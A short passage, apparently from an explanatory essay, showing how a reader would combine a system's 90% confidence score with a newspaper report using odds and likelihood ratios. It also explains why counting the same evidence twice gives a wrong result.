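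The label matters much less when the reader can inspect the evidence. Suppose the reader finds a newspaper report of the bridge's opening, and judges that such a report is 20 times as likely to exist if the bridge opened in 1932 as if it didn't. A score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, so adding the report would raise the odds to 180 to 1, or 99.4%. This is right only if the 90% didn't already depend on the report. If it did, the reader has counted the report twice and should judge the claim from the report alone. The reader can't tell which calculation is correct if the system's citations misrepresent the evidence behind its score.
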